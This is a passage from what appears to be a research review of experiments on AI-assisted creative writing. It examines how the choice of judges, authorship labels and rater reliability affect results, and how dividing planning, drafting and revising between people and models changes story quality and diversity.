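Such experiments have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.5, a researcher needs about 130 people, half with AI and half without. Detecting that novices gain 0.5 more than experts takes about 500, because the estimate combines the errors of four groups instead of two. Most of the experiments described so far had fewer people than that, which is one reason their claims about who benefits often conflict.

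Pooling data could replace some of this work if researchers shared individual scores as well as averages. They could then estimate the effects of skill, task and model together instead of one at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their own separate analyses can't isolate each factor's contribution. But pooling can't provide results for combinations that nobody has tested. If no study has tested experienced novelists with a 2026 model, for example, statistically adjusting results from students using GPT-4 won't show how the novelists would do.

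Researchers should also record how much practice people have had with AI, since using it is a different skill from writing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that when an AI explained its advice, human–AI teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone if people also learned whether their answers had been right, and worse than the better of the two if they didn't. People who have used chatbots for years may have had a lot of this feedback, while participants in 2023 had very little. An experiment repeated with each new model should therefore also recruit a new group to work without AI each time, in case people have changed too.

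## How the result depends on who judges and what they call quality

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the judging rather than the writing. Doshi and Hauser had ordinary readers rate stories, while McGuire and colleagues had professional poets score poems, and the two groups answered different questions. Comparing studies by skill, task or model treats their scores as measures of the same thing despite these differences.

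### Original stories and effective ones

Language models tend to write clear, coherent prose about familiar ideas, so a text can score higher on coherence and lower on originality. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports separate scores for originality and effectiveness. Fifty second-year university students in China wrote a short piece of fiction about work in 2040, half of them alone and half with GPT-2. GPT-5 wrote another 79 stories. Five trained graduate students scored each story from 1 to 5 on both scales. Originality meant being unlike familiar stories and containing something unexpected. Effectiveness meant being plausible, consistent and connected to real trends.

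| | Students alone | Students with GPT-2 | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.20 | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Effectiveness | 2.87 | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Average of the two | 3.04 | 2.96 | 3.38 |
| Stories in the "high on both" group | 7 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 10 of 79 |

The students working alone have the highest average for originality, and GPT-5 has the highest for effectiveness and for the two combined. The students also wrote the most stories that are strong on both scales, although those counts are small. With a weighted average, the students beat GPT-5 only if originality makes up more than about 78% of the score, because they lead by 0.27 on originality and trail by 0.95 on effectiveness.

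Even the lead on originality is uncertain. The researchers found no significant difference in originality when they compared all three groups, but a large difference (effect size 0.74) when they compared only the solo students with GPT-5. The two analyses imply very different spreads in the scores. Going by the three-group figures, the effect would be closer to 0.4.

The two scales gave different results only for stories AI wrote alone. Students who used GPT-2 scored slightly lower than solo students on both scales, but neither difference was significant. Their stories used harder words, as GPT-5's did, but were no more effective. GPT-2 was probably too weak to add polish. Because the AI-only stories came from GPT-5, the experiment can't show what the students contributed beyond what GPT-2 would have written alone.

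"Effectiveness" also reflects a particular taste. The raters' instructions called for plausible rather than magical technology, so a good fairy tale would have scored badly.

### Endings that few readers disliked

*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) tested a stronger model and a closer collaboration in a Japanese experiment. It recruited 58 readers through literature and creative writing circles, though only 62% described an active background in the field. The readers saw the openings of 25 stories by professional or amateur authors and ranked four endings for each. The story's author wrote one ending alone, and GPT-4 wrote one from the opening alone and another from a detailed prompt. The author wrote the fourth with GPT-4, selecting, editing and rewriting its text.

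An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. Random ranking would give each kind of ending an average of 5.5 points per story.

| Ending | Average total over 25 stories | Average per story |
|---|---|---|
| Author with GPT-4 | 145.0 | 5.80 |
| Author alone | 139.6 | 5.58 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 134.6 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4, opening only | 130.7 | 5.23 |

Each place in the ranking is worth three points, so collaboration beat the author's own ending by only about a fourteenth of a place, which was not a significant difference (effect size 0.20). The only clear result was that collaboration beat GPT-4 working from the opening alone (effect size 0.56). The test may also have put the authors at a disadvantage, because some of their endings came from early in longer works and seemed to skip parts of the plot.

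Readers differed most over the authors' own endings, which drew some of the highest scores and some very low ones. Scores for the collaborative endings varied least. An average hides this difference. Suppose ten readers each rank four endings. Five put one ending first and five put it last, while five put another second and five put it third. If points fall evenly from first place to last, both endings get the same average. A teacher choosing one story for a whole class might prefer the second ending, but a bookshop would probably sell more copies of the first.

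Asano and Bastos also write that collaboration ranked lowest for originality, but the readers never scored originality. The claim comes from two focus groups with seven people in all, who found the collaborative endings polished and safe but not distinctive. They thought the human endings conveyed emotion more subtly, for example through a contemptuous word for a professional mahjong player. These comments fit the idea that AI adds polish but makes work less original, though they are weaker evidence than the rankings.

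### Who readers think wrote it

Readers' opinions of a text also depend on who they think wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* reanalyses an experiment by Porter and Machery with ten poems. Five were by human poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the other five in the style of other poets. The experimenters told some readers, chosen at random, that a named poet had written each poem, told others that an AI program had, and gave a third group no information.

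The third group, of 230 readers, preferred the AI poems, rating them 5.30 out of seven on average, compared with 4.18 for the human poems. Among the other readers, those who thought a poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those who thought an AI had. If the label has the same effect on both kinds of poem, truthful labels would shrink the AI's lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3. Some of the 0.81 may reflect the poets' fame, since the human label always included a name.

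The label effect on the poems was 13.5% of the seven-point scale's range, much larger than Doshi and Hauser's gains from assistance, which were 0.19 to 0.45 points, or about 2% to 6% of the range of their nine-point scale. A penalty of the same relative size would lower an assisted story's rating by about 1.1 points and turn their largest gain into a loss of about 0.6. The real penalty would probably be smaller, because the poems were labeled as written by AI, not as written with its help. But a study that tells raters which works involved AI could find harm even if the assisted works were better.

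Readers still guess whether AI was used when no one tells them. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) showed 126 Czech speakers, mostly students, an unlabelled mix of stanzas from published poems and stanzas that GPT-4.5 had written to continue the same poems. The readers guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

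| Average liking (0 to 4) | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| By actual author | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| By the author readers guessed | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Marklová and colleagues found that readers preferred the AI's stanzas, but also strongly preferred stanzas they believed were human. The researchers can't tell whether readers marked down stanzas that seemed artificial or assumed that stanzas they disliked came from an AI. By labelling poems at random, Porter and Machery showed that beliefs can change ratings, but readers may also guess whether a poem is human from how much they like it. In the group that saw no labels, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to attribute a poem to a human for each extra point they gave it.

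A study that hides AI use from judges comes closer to measuring the text itself, though judges may still mark down work that sounds like AI. Its results are most relevant to settings like an anonymous writing competition. A study that discloses AI use measures how readers respond when they know about it, which is more useful to a publisher that has to label its books.

The Czech poems also show why readers may like AI verse. In the modern category, where the human poems were mostly free verse, GPT-4.5's stanzas rhymed more and scored 2.49 for making sense, compared with 1.61 for the poets' stanzas. One poem with an anti-war theme was about a meeting in a jellyfish museum, and GPT-4.5 continued it with rhymes like those of a clichéd romance. Such a stanza may be easier for a casual reader to enjoy, though a poet may find it trite.

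### Trained readers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared these two kinds of reader in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors. Twenty-eight readers trained in such programmes and 516 college-educated general readers then read pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written without knowing which was which.

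The results come as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a reader picks the AI's excerpt with the odds that they pick the human's. The ratio was 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. Each pair has only one winner, so the square root of the ratio gives the odds that the AI wins:

trained readers: √0.13 ≈ 0.36, or a 27% chance of choosing the AI's excerpt

general readers: √1.82 ≈ 1.35, or a 57% chance

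If quality scores follow bell curves, these percentages correspond to effect sizes of about −0.9 and +0.25. Changing the judges shifts the result by more than one standard deviation, about four times the average gain of 0.27 that Holzner and colleagues estimated for AI assistance. The comparison is between AI and trained writers rather than between assisted and solo work, so judges may matter more or less in a typical co-creation study.

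The size of the gap also depends on how researchers count votes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a very similar comparison but counts the majority verdict on each pair. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers. Fine-tuning the AI on an author's books shrank that gap to 6.7 points. Counting majority verdicts exaggerates individual preferences. If three judges each have a 73% chance of preferring the human text and decide independently, the majority will prefer it 82% of the time.

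The trained readers may not have been fully blind. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through a program that detects AI writing, and the more AI-like the program rated an excerpt, the less the trained readers liked it. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés explained about 16% of the link. Trained readers may dislike weak prose that general readers tolerate, or they may recognise an AI's style and mark it down for that reason. They had also written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own, they may have preferred work by people with similar training.

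Results also differ between average readers and experts in other comparisons of AI and human writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists studies in which average readers preferred AI texts even to those of top writers, and one in which literary experts preferred professional writers to AI. Its own analysis finds a group of mostly lay readers who value accessible text with varied vocabulary. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports that experts and literature enthusiasts judged very short Spanish stories differently, and recommends using both groups as judges.

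Expert judges don't always rate AI-assisted work lower. Business experts preferred the ideas made with AI in Lee and Chung's experiments, as did the carmaker's raters in Maier and colleagues'. Experts and customers may largely agree on whether a product is useful, but literary training teaches people to notice familiar phrasing. The professional poets in McGuire and colleagues' experiments may therefore have been harder to please than general readers. The raters in those experiments and in Doshi and Hauser's may both have judged accurately by their own standards.

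### Disagreement between raters

Readers with similar backgrounds disagree too. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers.

Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable, but often not reliable enough. *CLIN* (2026) reports that the averages of five raters who scored short Persian literary texts had a reliability of 0.395 for originality and 0.489 for creativity. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the texts rather than between the raters. By a standard formula, the originality figure implies a reliability of about 0.12 for a single rater, and it would take about 30 raters to reach 0.8, a common target.

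Unreliable scores also make real differences look smaller, because they add to the spread. If assistance truly raised originality by 0.5 standard deviations, five raters this unreliable would produce an average effect of

0.5 × √0.395 ≈ 0.31

A researcher would need about 320 writers instead of 130 to detect it reliably. A study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a moderate one.

Training can raise agreement among raters. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the five raters scored a sample of texts and discussed their differences before scoring the rest, and the reliability of their originality scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. But raters who learn a shared standard may agree more with each other without agreeing more with other readers.

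Disagreement among raters affects comparisons between groups less than judgments of single works. In *EvolvR* (2025), four expert annotators scored stories by several AI models. Their overall rankings of the models correlated above 0.91, but their scores for individual stories correlated at only about 0.49 to 0.59, with less agreement on surprise than on relevance. Random differences in scoring cancel out over many stories, so an experiment can detect a better group average even if its raters can't reliably pick the best story.

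Differences in taste don't cancel out in the same way. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement as a lasting feature of creative evaluation rather than an error. If half the readers love a story and half hate it, a larger sample gives a more precise average, but that average still doesn't describe either half.

Judges can disagree more when the question is vague. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three annotators compared the outputs of two AI systems on 14 prompts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 for creativity but −0.17 for quality, slightly worse than chance. Fourteen prompts are too few for precise figures, but the annotators may have meant different things by "quality". Studies that report only an overall quality score could have the same problem.

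### How makers rate their own work

People who use AI also judge their own work, and they often rate it as less creative than what they make alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 American adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a single seven-point question about how creative each work was, the solo works averaged 5.40 and the assisted ones 4.48. A second study, with 250 British adults, found almost the same averages, 5.36 and 4.48.

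These ratings describe how people felt about their work, and the feelings were consistent. People in the British study also reported feeling less authentic while making the assisted work and putting less love into it. People who write for pleasure have good reason to care about that.

But these ratings are weak evidence of how good the works would seem to other people, because only the makers rated them. Each person compared two different works, and the solo one may have been a project they were proud of while the assisted one was a quick job. In the British study, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or DIY project for their solo work, but only 25 did for their assisted work. The makers also knew when AI had helped, so they may have rated the assisted work lower for that reason, as people did with the labelled poems.

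The British participants also rated their assisted work lower for quality, 4.92 against 5.38, but the gap disappeared once Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort people said they had put in. The gap may therefore reflect people's tendency to value work more when it takes more effort.

Makers are sometimes right about their own work. In McGuire and colleagues' study, the editors thought less of their own poems than the solo writers did of theirs, and the poets agreed with the editors. But Doshi and Hauser's assisted writers didn't notice the improvement that readers saw, so a maker's opinion can't substitute for a reader's.

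### A scoring design that could settle the matter

The experiment that would separate the effects of skill, task and model could also show how much the judging matters. A group of experts and a group of ordinary readers from the intended audience would both score every piece, and the researchers would report each group's scores separately. They would report the writers' opinions of their own work as a third result, not as a substitute for readers' scores.

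A better study would have raters score originality, craft and enjoyment on separate, clearly defined scales. Before seeing the results, the researchers would state which scale or combination they counted as creativity. Ideally, different raters would score each scale, so that admiration for the prose wouldn't raise the originality score. The researchers would also report how many readers chose each piece as their favourite, because a story that divides readers can have the same average score as one that everyone finds acceptable.

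Some readers would see no label and would guess who wrote the piece only after scoring it. Others would see a randomly assigned label saying that it was written by a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Because the same text would appear with different labels, the researchers could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of believing that AI was involved. They could also measure the penalty for "AI help", which the poetry experiment did not measure.

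The number of raters an experiment needs depends on its question. If the true effect is 0.5 and scores are as reliable as the Persian originality ratings, an experiment could use 320 writers with five raters per piece (about 1,600 ratings per scale) or about 160 writers with 30 raters per piece (about 4,800). More writers are therefore a better use of ratings for comparing group averages, while 30 raters per piece would be better for finding the best individual works. Some raters should also score the same pieces again a few weeks later. If they agree with their earlier scores but not with other raters, the disagreement is a matter of taste, and more raters won't remove it.

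Researchers can't settle how much originality should count by choosing a better scoring method. But if they score originality and craft separately, readers can judge the results by whichever they care about more.

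## How the result depends on which part of the work the person keeps

Originality and craft may come from different stages of writing. A writer plans a story by finding and outlining an idea, drafts the story, reviews the draft for problems, and revises it. If originality comes mostly from the plan, a person who plans a story and lets an AI draft it keeps the stage that matters most for originality and hands over the one where AI is strongest. Someone who edits an AI's finished story leaves most of the planning to the AI and keeps the reviewing and revising.

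Which part of the work the person keeps could explain some of the conflicts between experiments. Doshi and Hauser's writers took a plot from GPT-4 and wrote the sentences themselves, while McGuire and colleagues' editors started from a complete poem. But those experiments also used different tasks, models and judges. A proper test would keep these the same and change only who does which stage. Four recent studies come close to that. Their findings are fairly consistent on how the division of labour affects variety, but much less so on quality.

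### Approving a story or planning one

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (November 2026), Kartik Hosanagar and Daehwan Ahn had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. On the second day, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working.

In the Human Confirmation design, ChatGPT did everything from the first idea to the final edit. The student asked for each step and could accept the result or ask for another, but could not offer ideas. In Human Creativity, the student found the idea and wrote the outline without ChatGPT, which then drafted and edited the story. In Copilot, the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout, and either could start a stage. Four raters, two of them fellow students, scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing how the student had produced it.

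Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's ratings changed between the two days. The change in overall quality was 0.43 points worse under Human Confirmation than under Copilot (P = 0.007), a gap so large that it would be very unlikely if the two designs were equally good. It was also 0.27 points worse than under Human Creativity, but that difference missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.079). Human Creativity and Copilot didn't differ reliably.

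The evidence that people should plan alone is weaker than the evidence that they should contribute something, and it also depends on the analysis. An earlier version of *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, from December 2024, compared only the second-day ratings and found that Human Confirmation trailed Human Creativity by 0.34 points and Copilot by 0.32, both significant gaps. Together with the improvement figures, these gaps imply that the Copilot students had written slightly weaker solo stories than the Human Confirmation students, and the Human Creativity students slightly stronger ones. Measuring improvement therefore favours Copilot a little and puts Human Creativity at a disadvantage. Human Confirmation comes last under either method, and both are reasonable.

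Human Confirmation also seemed to make stories less interesting than the ones the same students had written alone. The average interestingness rating fell from 4.96 to 4.72 (P = 0.046). This result is fragile because five quality ratings and three designs give 15 such before-and-after comparisons, and one of them could easily fall just under 0.05 by chance.

### Why the solo story's place matters

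A bigger problem with the fall in interestingness is that every student wrote the solo story first, so the change combines the effect of ChatGPT with the effect of writing stories for a second day. If practice alone would have raised the rating by 0.1, ChatGPT lowered it by 0.34. If tiredness alone would have lowered it by 0.24, ChatGPT had no effect. Students also finished 36% faster on the second day, and there is no way to tell how much of that was due to ChatGPT.

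The comparison between designs doesn't have this problem. All three groups had the same practice and the same chance to get bored, so any effect of the second day cancels out when one group's change is subtracted from another's. The experiment can therefore show that handing over everything is worse than sharing the work, but not whether any of the three designs beats writing alone. A fourth group writing its second story without AI would have made that comparison possible.

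The students who lost most under Human Confirmation were the better writers. The earlier version of the paper offers an explanation based on the divergent association task. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 85.7 over twenty attempts and the students averaged 82.2, but individual students ranged from 65 to 95. Weaker students could gain from ChatGPT's ideas, but stronger ones had better ideas of their own and no way to use them. If this is right, the damage should shrink as models improve, since fewer students would have better ideas than the model.

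Hosanagar and Ahn expect the effect on enjoyment to last longer. Students in the Human Confirmation group rated the process as less flexible than writing alone (4.31 against 5.10), and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". They also expressed less pride in their stories than students in the other two groups. A better model would probably write better stories, but it wouldn't make students feel the stories were more their own.

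### Keeping stories different

The three designs differed more clearly in how alike the stories were. To measure this, Hosanagar and Ahn compared the stories' embeddings, as Doshi and Hauser had done. They also had GPT-4o label each story with one or more of nine genres and compared the labels.

| Design | Who planned | Who drafted and edited | Similarity of content | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
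| Writing alone (first day) | Student | Student | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Human Creativity | Student | ChatGPT | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Copilot | Both | Both | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| Human Confirmation | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.779 | 0.592 |

When students took part in the planning, the mix of genres stayed as varied as in the solo stories. When ChatGPT planned, each story drew on more genres (4.1 on average, against 3.5 for solo stories), but the stories drew on the same genres as one another, so the collection was less varied. Young adult fiction, which dominated the solo stories, gave way to fantasy, mystery and science fiction.

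Human planning prevented about half of the rise in similarity. The Human Creativity stories were more alike than the solo stories by 0.063, compared with 0.132 for the Human Confirmation stories. The solo figure comes from the first day, and stories might have become more or less varied on the second day even without AI. But the ranking of the three assisted designs doesn't depend on the solo figure.

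Students in the Human Creativity group spent more time on the outline but less on the draft, and total time was similar under all three designs.

### One person in a chain of AIs

Li and colleagues divided the work more finely. They used a transmission chain, in which each contributor changes the previous one's work and passes it on. The chains had six steps, each taken by a different contributor: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision.

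Some chains were made up entirely of people and others entirely of GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people held one role and GPT-4 Turbo did everything else. The 333 participants and the AI produced 427 stories, but the experiment was smaller than that number suggests. Each chain yielded up to three versions of one story, so there were only 153 chains, or about 25 for each of the six arrangements. Another 227 people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7, with four ratings per story.

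The AI-only stories averaged 5.10 for creativity and the human-only stories 4.35, but the human stories were much more varied, scoring 0.53 for diversity against 0.19 for the AI stories. Adding a person to the AI chain recovered some of that variety, and how much depended on the person's role. Diversity in the final versions was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they drafted and 0.21 when they only reviewed.

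Reviewing had so little effect because a review changes the story only if the reviser acts on it, and according to Li and colleagues, the revisers mostly ignored the advice.

The effects of human planning and human drafting are harder to tell apart, because the first drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. As GPT-4 Turbo reviewed and revised the stories, diversity fell by 0.04 for those with a human plan and by 0.08 for those with a human draft.

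The likely reason is that people and AI revise differently. Li and colleagues had another AI model, Grok 4.6, label every change in the human-only and AI-only chains. In the AI-only chains, 44% of the labels were for rewording and 10% were for adding detail, so the plot usually stayed the same. People more often deleted parts of the story (14%) or turned them into something else (8%).

Two AI chains that started from the same prompt, for instance, both produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing a daughter. Two human chains from that prompt produced one story about an AI's first moments of consciousness and another about a group of scientists afraid of an AI waking up. If a person puts a premise like the human ones in the plan, GPT-4 Turbo will keep it through several rounds of rewording and add the polish that raters like. If the person writes the draft instead,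 the premise has already come from the AI's plan, and some of what makes the draft unusual is in the wording, which the AI then replaces.

When people revise last, their changes stay in the final story. But they start from a polished draft that raters already like, and they tend to cut and alter it. The revised stories averaged 4.54 for creativity, closer to the human-only stories than to the AI-only ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend planning as the best balance. The planner can make the story different without making it less polished, because the AI does all the writing afterwards.

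The labels cover only the human-only and AI-only chains, so this explanation of the mixed chains is inferred from how people and AI each behave alone. It fits the results well, though.

### How firm the creativity result is

The differences in diversity are large, and chance can't plausibly explain them. The differences in creativity are much less certain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in final creativity among the four mixed arrangements. The 95% interval for the human-revised stories runs from 4.09 to 4.97, so the loss in creativity could be serious or trivial.

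"Planning preserved AI-level creativity" therefore means that the experiment detected no loss, though with about 25 chains per arrangement it could have missed a moderate one. The stories people planned also showed no significant advantage over the human-only stories. Among the mixed chains, only those in which people reviewed reliably beat the human-only ones, and in those GPT-4 Turbo wrote every word of the story.

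The amount of human work varied too. Chains with a human planner had one person, who contributed once, while chains with human revisers had two people, who each revised once. Part of the extra diversity from revision may come from the second person.

The best role for the person also depends on how much diversity matters. Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and found which human role ranked first at every possible weighting of the two. Reviewing ranked first when diversity had less than 20% of the weight, planning between 20% and 50%, and revising above 50%. A teacher who wants one good story for a class would therefore choose a different role for the person than a magazine editor who wants fifty distinct stories.

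Enjoyment varied less between roles. People who drafted enjoyed the work more than people who reviewed, but people felt they had contributed about the same amount whichever role they had. The planners never saw their story again, which may have made it easier to feel satisfied with it, whereas a novelist who gave an AI an outline would have to read the resulting draft.

### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

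The person can also keep the lead by developing an idea instead of handing it to the AI. Maier and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work in their experiment on new uses for car features, in which raters preferred the ideas that GPT-4.1 had rewritten. The researchers call this rewriting model-led interaction because the AI does the creative work and the person mostly approves it. In the human-led versions, the AI prompts the person to do the work.

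Two versions were human-led. In one, GPT-4.1 offered three alternative ideas and then three suggestions for developing the chosen one, and the person wrote the result. In the other, GPT-4.1 supplied facts and comparisons from other fields to help the person find alternatives, then asked questions about how the chosen idea would work. A fourth group chatted with GPT-4.1 however they liked, and a fifth had no AI. The study had 486 participants, split about equally among the five groups.

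| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Quality is the average of originality and usefulness as judged by the carmaker's staff. Compared with no AI, rewriting raised quality the most (effect size 0.55), and questions raised it less, but still significantly (0.36). Suggestions and free chat made no reliable difference. Questions also led to much more varied ideas than rewriting did (0.76), and people felt the ideas were more their own (0.57).

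Differences in workload help explain this. People who answered the AI's questions found the task about as demanding as people who had no AI, while people whose ideas the AI rewrote found it much easier. Maier and colleagues also read 20 conversations from each group. In the question group, 60% of people developed their idea substantially and the other 40% also added something new. In the suggestion group, 80% either changed nothing or added minor details that the AI had mostly proposed. People can simply accept a finished suggestion, but they have to answer a question themselves.

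Maier and colleagues' conclusion that questions preserve ownership holds only in comparison with the other AI groups. People who answered questions rated their ownership at 5.71, compared with 6.11 for people with no AI. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and is probably not due to chance.

The question version also gave participants information. One participant wanted to use a car's cameras for video calls. When GPT-4.1 mentioned that the cameras worked in low light and in infrared, the participant turned the idea into a security system that detects threats. The participant made the connection, but the AI provided the fact that prompted it. A teacher who asked the same questions without knowing about infrared cameras might have got less out of the participant.

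### A second test with student products

The first experiment limited people in the rewriting group to an opening idea of ten words but didn't limit the other groups, so the comparison between them was flawed. Maier and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment, in which all 640 people started from at most 15 words. The task was to invent a product for UK students that would sell for under £40, and 320 students rated the results.

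Questions and rewriting again raised quality, this time by almost the same amount (0.49 and 0.50). Suggestions and free chat again had no measurable effect on quality. Questions led to more varied products than rewriting did, though by a smaller margin than before (0.39).

In the second experiment, suggestions produced far more varied products than rewriting did (a gap of 1.04), though the first experiment found no reliable difference. The second experiment also included a slower form of rewriting, in which the model offered choices over two rounds instead of rewriting the idea in one go. This version raised quality by 0.39, and its products weren't reliably less varied than those made with questions. But people who used it felt much less ownership of the results than people who had answered questions (a gap of 1.33).

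The two experiments give good evidence that an AI can raise quality without reducing variety, for example by asking questions. It is less clear who has to lead. The slower rewriting avoided most of the loss of variety even though the model was in charge, and the suggestions didn't improve quality in either experiment, although they left the person in charge.

### Borrowed ideas and borrowed words

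Of the designs described so far, only free chat let people work as they would at home. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 students in a laboratory at Ca' Foscari University of Venice to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could create something just by thinking. They gave 212 of the students unrestricted access to ChatGPT beside the text box and recorded what they did with it, while the other 148 wrote without it. Four Italian-speaking raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

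Access to ChatGPT raised the average score from about 5.7 to 6.1, an effect size of about 0.3. The gain shrinks to 0.30 points after adjusting for the length of the text and for differences between the students. About 77% of those with access used it. They scored 0.41 points higher than the students without access, while those who ignored it scored 0.08 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures add up to the overall gain:

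0.77 × 0.41 + 0.23 × (−0.08) ≈ 0.30

Atzori and colleagues conclude that the whole benefit comes from active use. The students chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the users may have differed from the rest in other ways. Students who owned more books used it less, and those with more experience of AI used it more. One check relies only on the random assignment. If having ChatGPT available does nothing for people who ignore it, the 0.30-point gain came entirely from the 77% who used it, who must have gained 0.30 / 0.77 ≈ 0.39 points on average. That is close to 0.41, so the conclusion seems sound.

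The best number of messages to send is less certain. Scores rose with the number of messages up to about eight and then fell. But students sent only about three on average, so the fall is based on a small number of heavy users, and struggling students may have sent more.

Atzori and colleagues then asked whether ChatGPT helped by supplying ideas or wording. Just over 40% of the students with access asked it for an idea at least once. To measure borrowed wording, the researchers compared each finished text with everything ChatGPT had written for that student, on a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1. They then used a mediation analysis, the method McGuire and colleagues used to study confidence, to estimate how much of the benefit of asking for ideas came from borrowed wording.

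Students who asked for an idea had an overlap that was 0.303 higher, and each full point of overlap went with a score 0.848 higher. Multiplying these gives the indirect effect:

0.303 × 0.848 ≈ 0.26 points

The total difference between students who asked for ideas and students who didn't was 0.44 points, and the overlap with ChatGPT's language accounted for about 58% of it. Atzori and colleagues call the remaining 0.19 points negligible and conclude that asking for an idea helps mainly because people then keep more of ChatGPT's language.

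That conclusion is too strong. The remaining 0.19 points are too uncertain to call negligible, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7. The 0.26 is also just short of statistical significance in this version of the analysis, though it is significant in others.

The overlap measure can treat part of a borrowed idea as borrowed wording, because it counts shared words and gives extra weight to unusual ones, which are the most likely to carry an idea. If ChatGPT suggests a library of lost languages and the student writes it up entirely in their own sentences, the words "library", "lost" and "languages" still appear in both texts. A student who pastes in a finished draft and asks for corrections would also score high, because ChatGPT would repeat most of the student's own words.

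In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers could read GPT-4's plots but not paste them. Their stories improved anyway, so an idea can help even when the person writes every sentence. In a laboratory experiment by Zhu and Zou, which Atzori and colleagues describe, texts with more overlap scored higher, but texts scored lower when the AI, rather than the person, had introduced more of their keywords. Zhu and Zou take this as a sign that creativity declines when the AI leads on ideas. Atzori and colleagues reply that this measure also depends on the finished text, so it can't cleanly separate ideas from wording.

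### What planning protects

Hosanagar and Ahn's study of students and Li and colleagues' study of chains both support the view that human planning keeps works different from one another. Although the studies used different models, story lengths and measures of variety, human planning prevented about half of the loss of variety in both. Their explanations are also compatible. The plan settles the premise, and an AI that drafts from a plan mostly keeps that premise.

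Planning without AI only partly keeps people's work from becoming more alike, and how much it helps depends on how much planning they do. Jo and Raghavan gave story writers up to five minutes to plan without AI, and the finished stories were still more alike than solo stories. The students in Human Creativity wrote a seven-part outline, a more detailed plan that left less of the content to ChatGPT.

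Starting without AI may do less to preserve variety when the task is to list ideas. Qin and colleagues found that the ideas of people who wrote three before using GPT-4 overlapped less with the model's, but they found no significant difference in the diversity of participants' ideas. People who avoid the AI's ideas may still think of the same obvious ones as each other.

The effect of planning on quality is much less settled. In *The Hidden Cost of Human-First Collaboration*, people who began alone resisted the AI's improvements. The planners in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment had less chance to do this, because ChatGPT wrote everything after the outline. A person who plans a story and keeps full control of the text may hold on to a weak plot longer.

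### When handing over everything works

The studies conflict most clearly on the design in which the AI does nearly everything. Human Confirmation was the worst of Hosanagar and Ahn's three designs. But Li and colleagues' AI-only stories scored higher on creativity than stories by people alone, and in Maier and colleagues' first experiment, the rewritten ideas scored highest on quality.

Differences between the AI models probably explain much of this disagreement. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 1,000-word stories, a length at which it struggled to keep a plot consistent, and some of the students could do better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote stories of a few hundred words at most, and raters preferred them to stories by ordinary people. GPT-4.1 rewrote ideas of at most ten words about new uses for car features. Keeping a person in a stage of the work lowers quality if the AI is better at that stage and raises it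 if the AI is worse. This fits the findings that human revisers made GPT-4 Turbo's stories worse and that ChatGPT 3.5 held back strong students.

Advice on how to divide the work between person and model will therefore go out of date faster if it is aimed at quality than if it is aimed at variety, because even a model that writes better than everybody can still give everybody similar plots.

Studies also disagree about drafting. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked expert and non-expert writers to write advertisements, and measured quality by the clicks they received on social media. Some writers used the AI as a ghostwriter, which did most of the writing, and others as a sounding board, which commented on their drafts. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements. The ghostwriter didn't help significantly and made the experts' advertisements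 worse, which the researchers attribute to anchoring.

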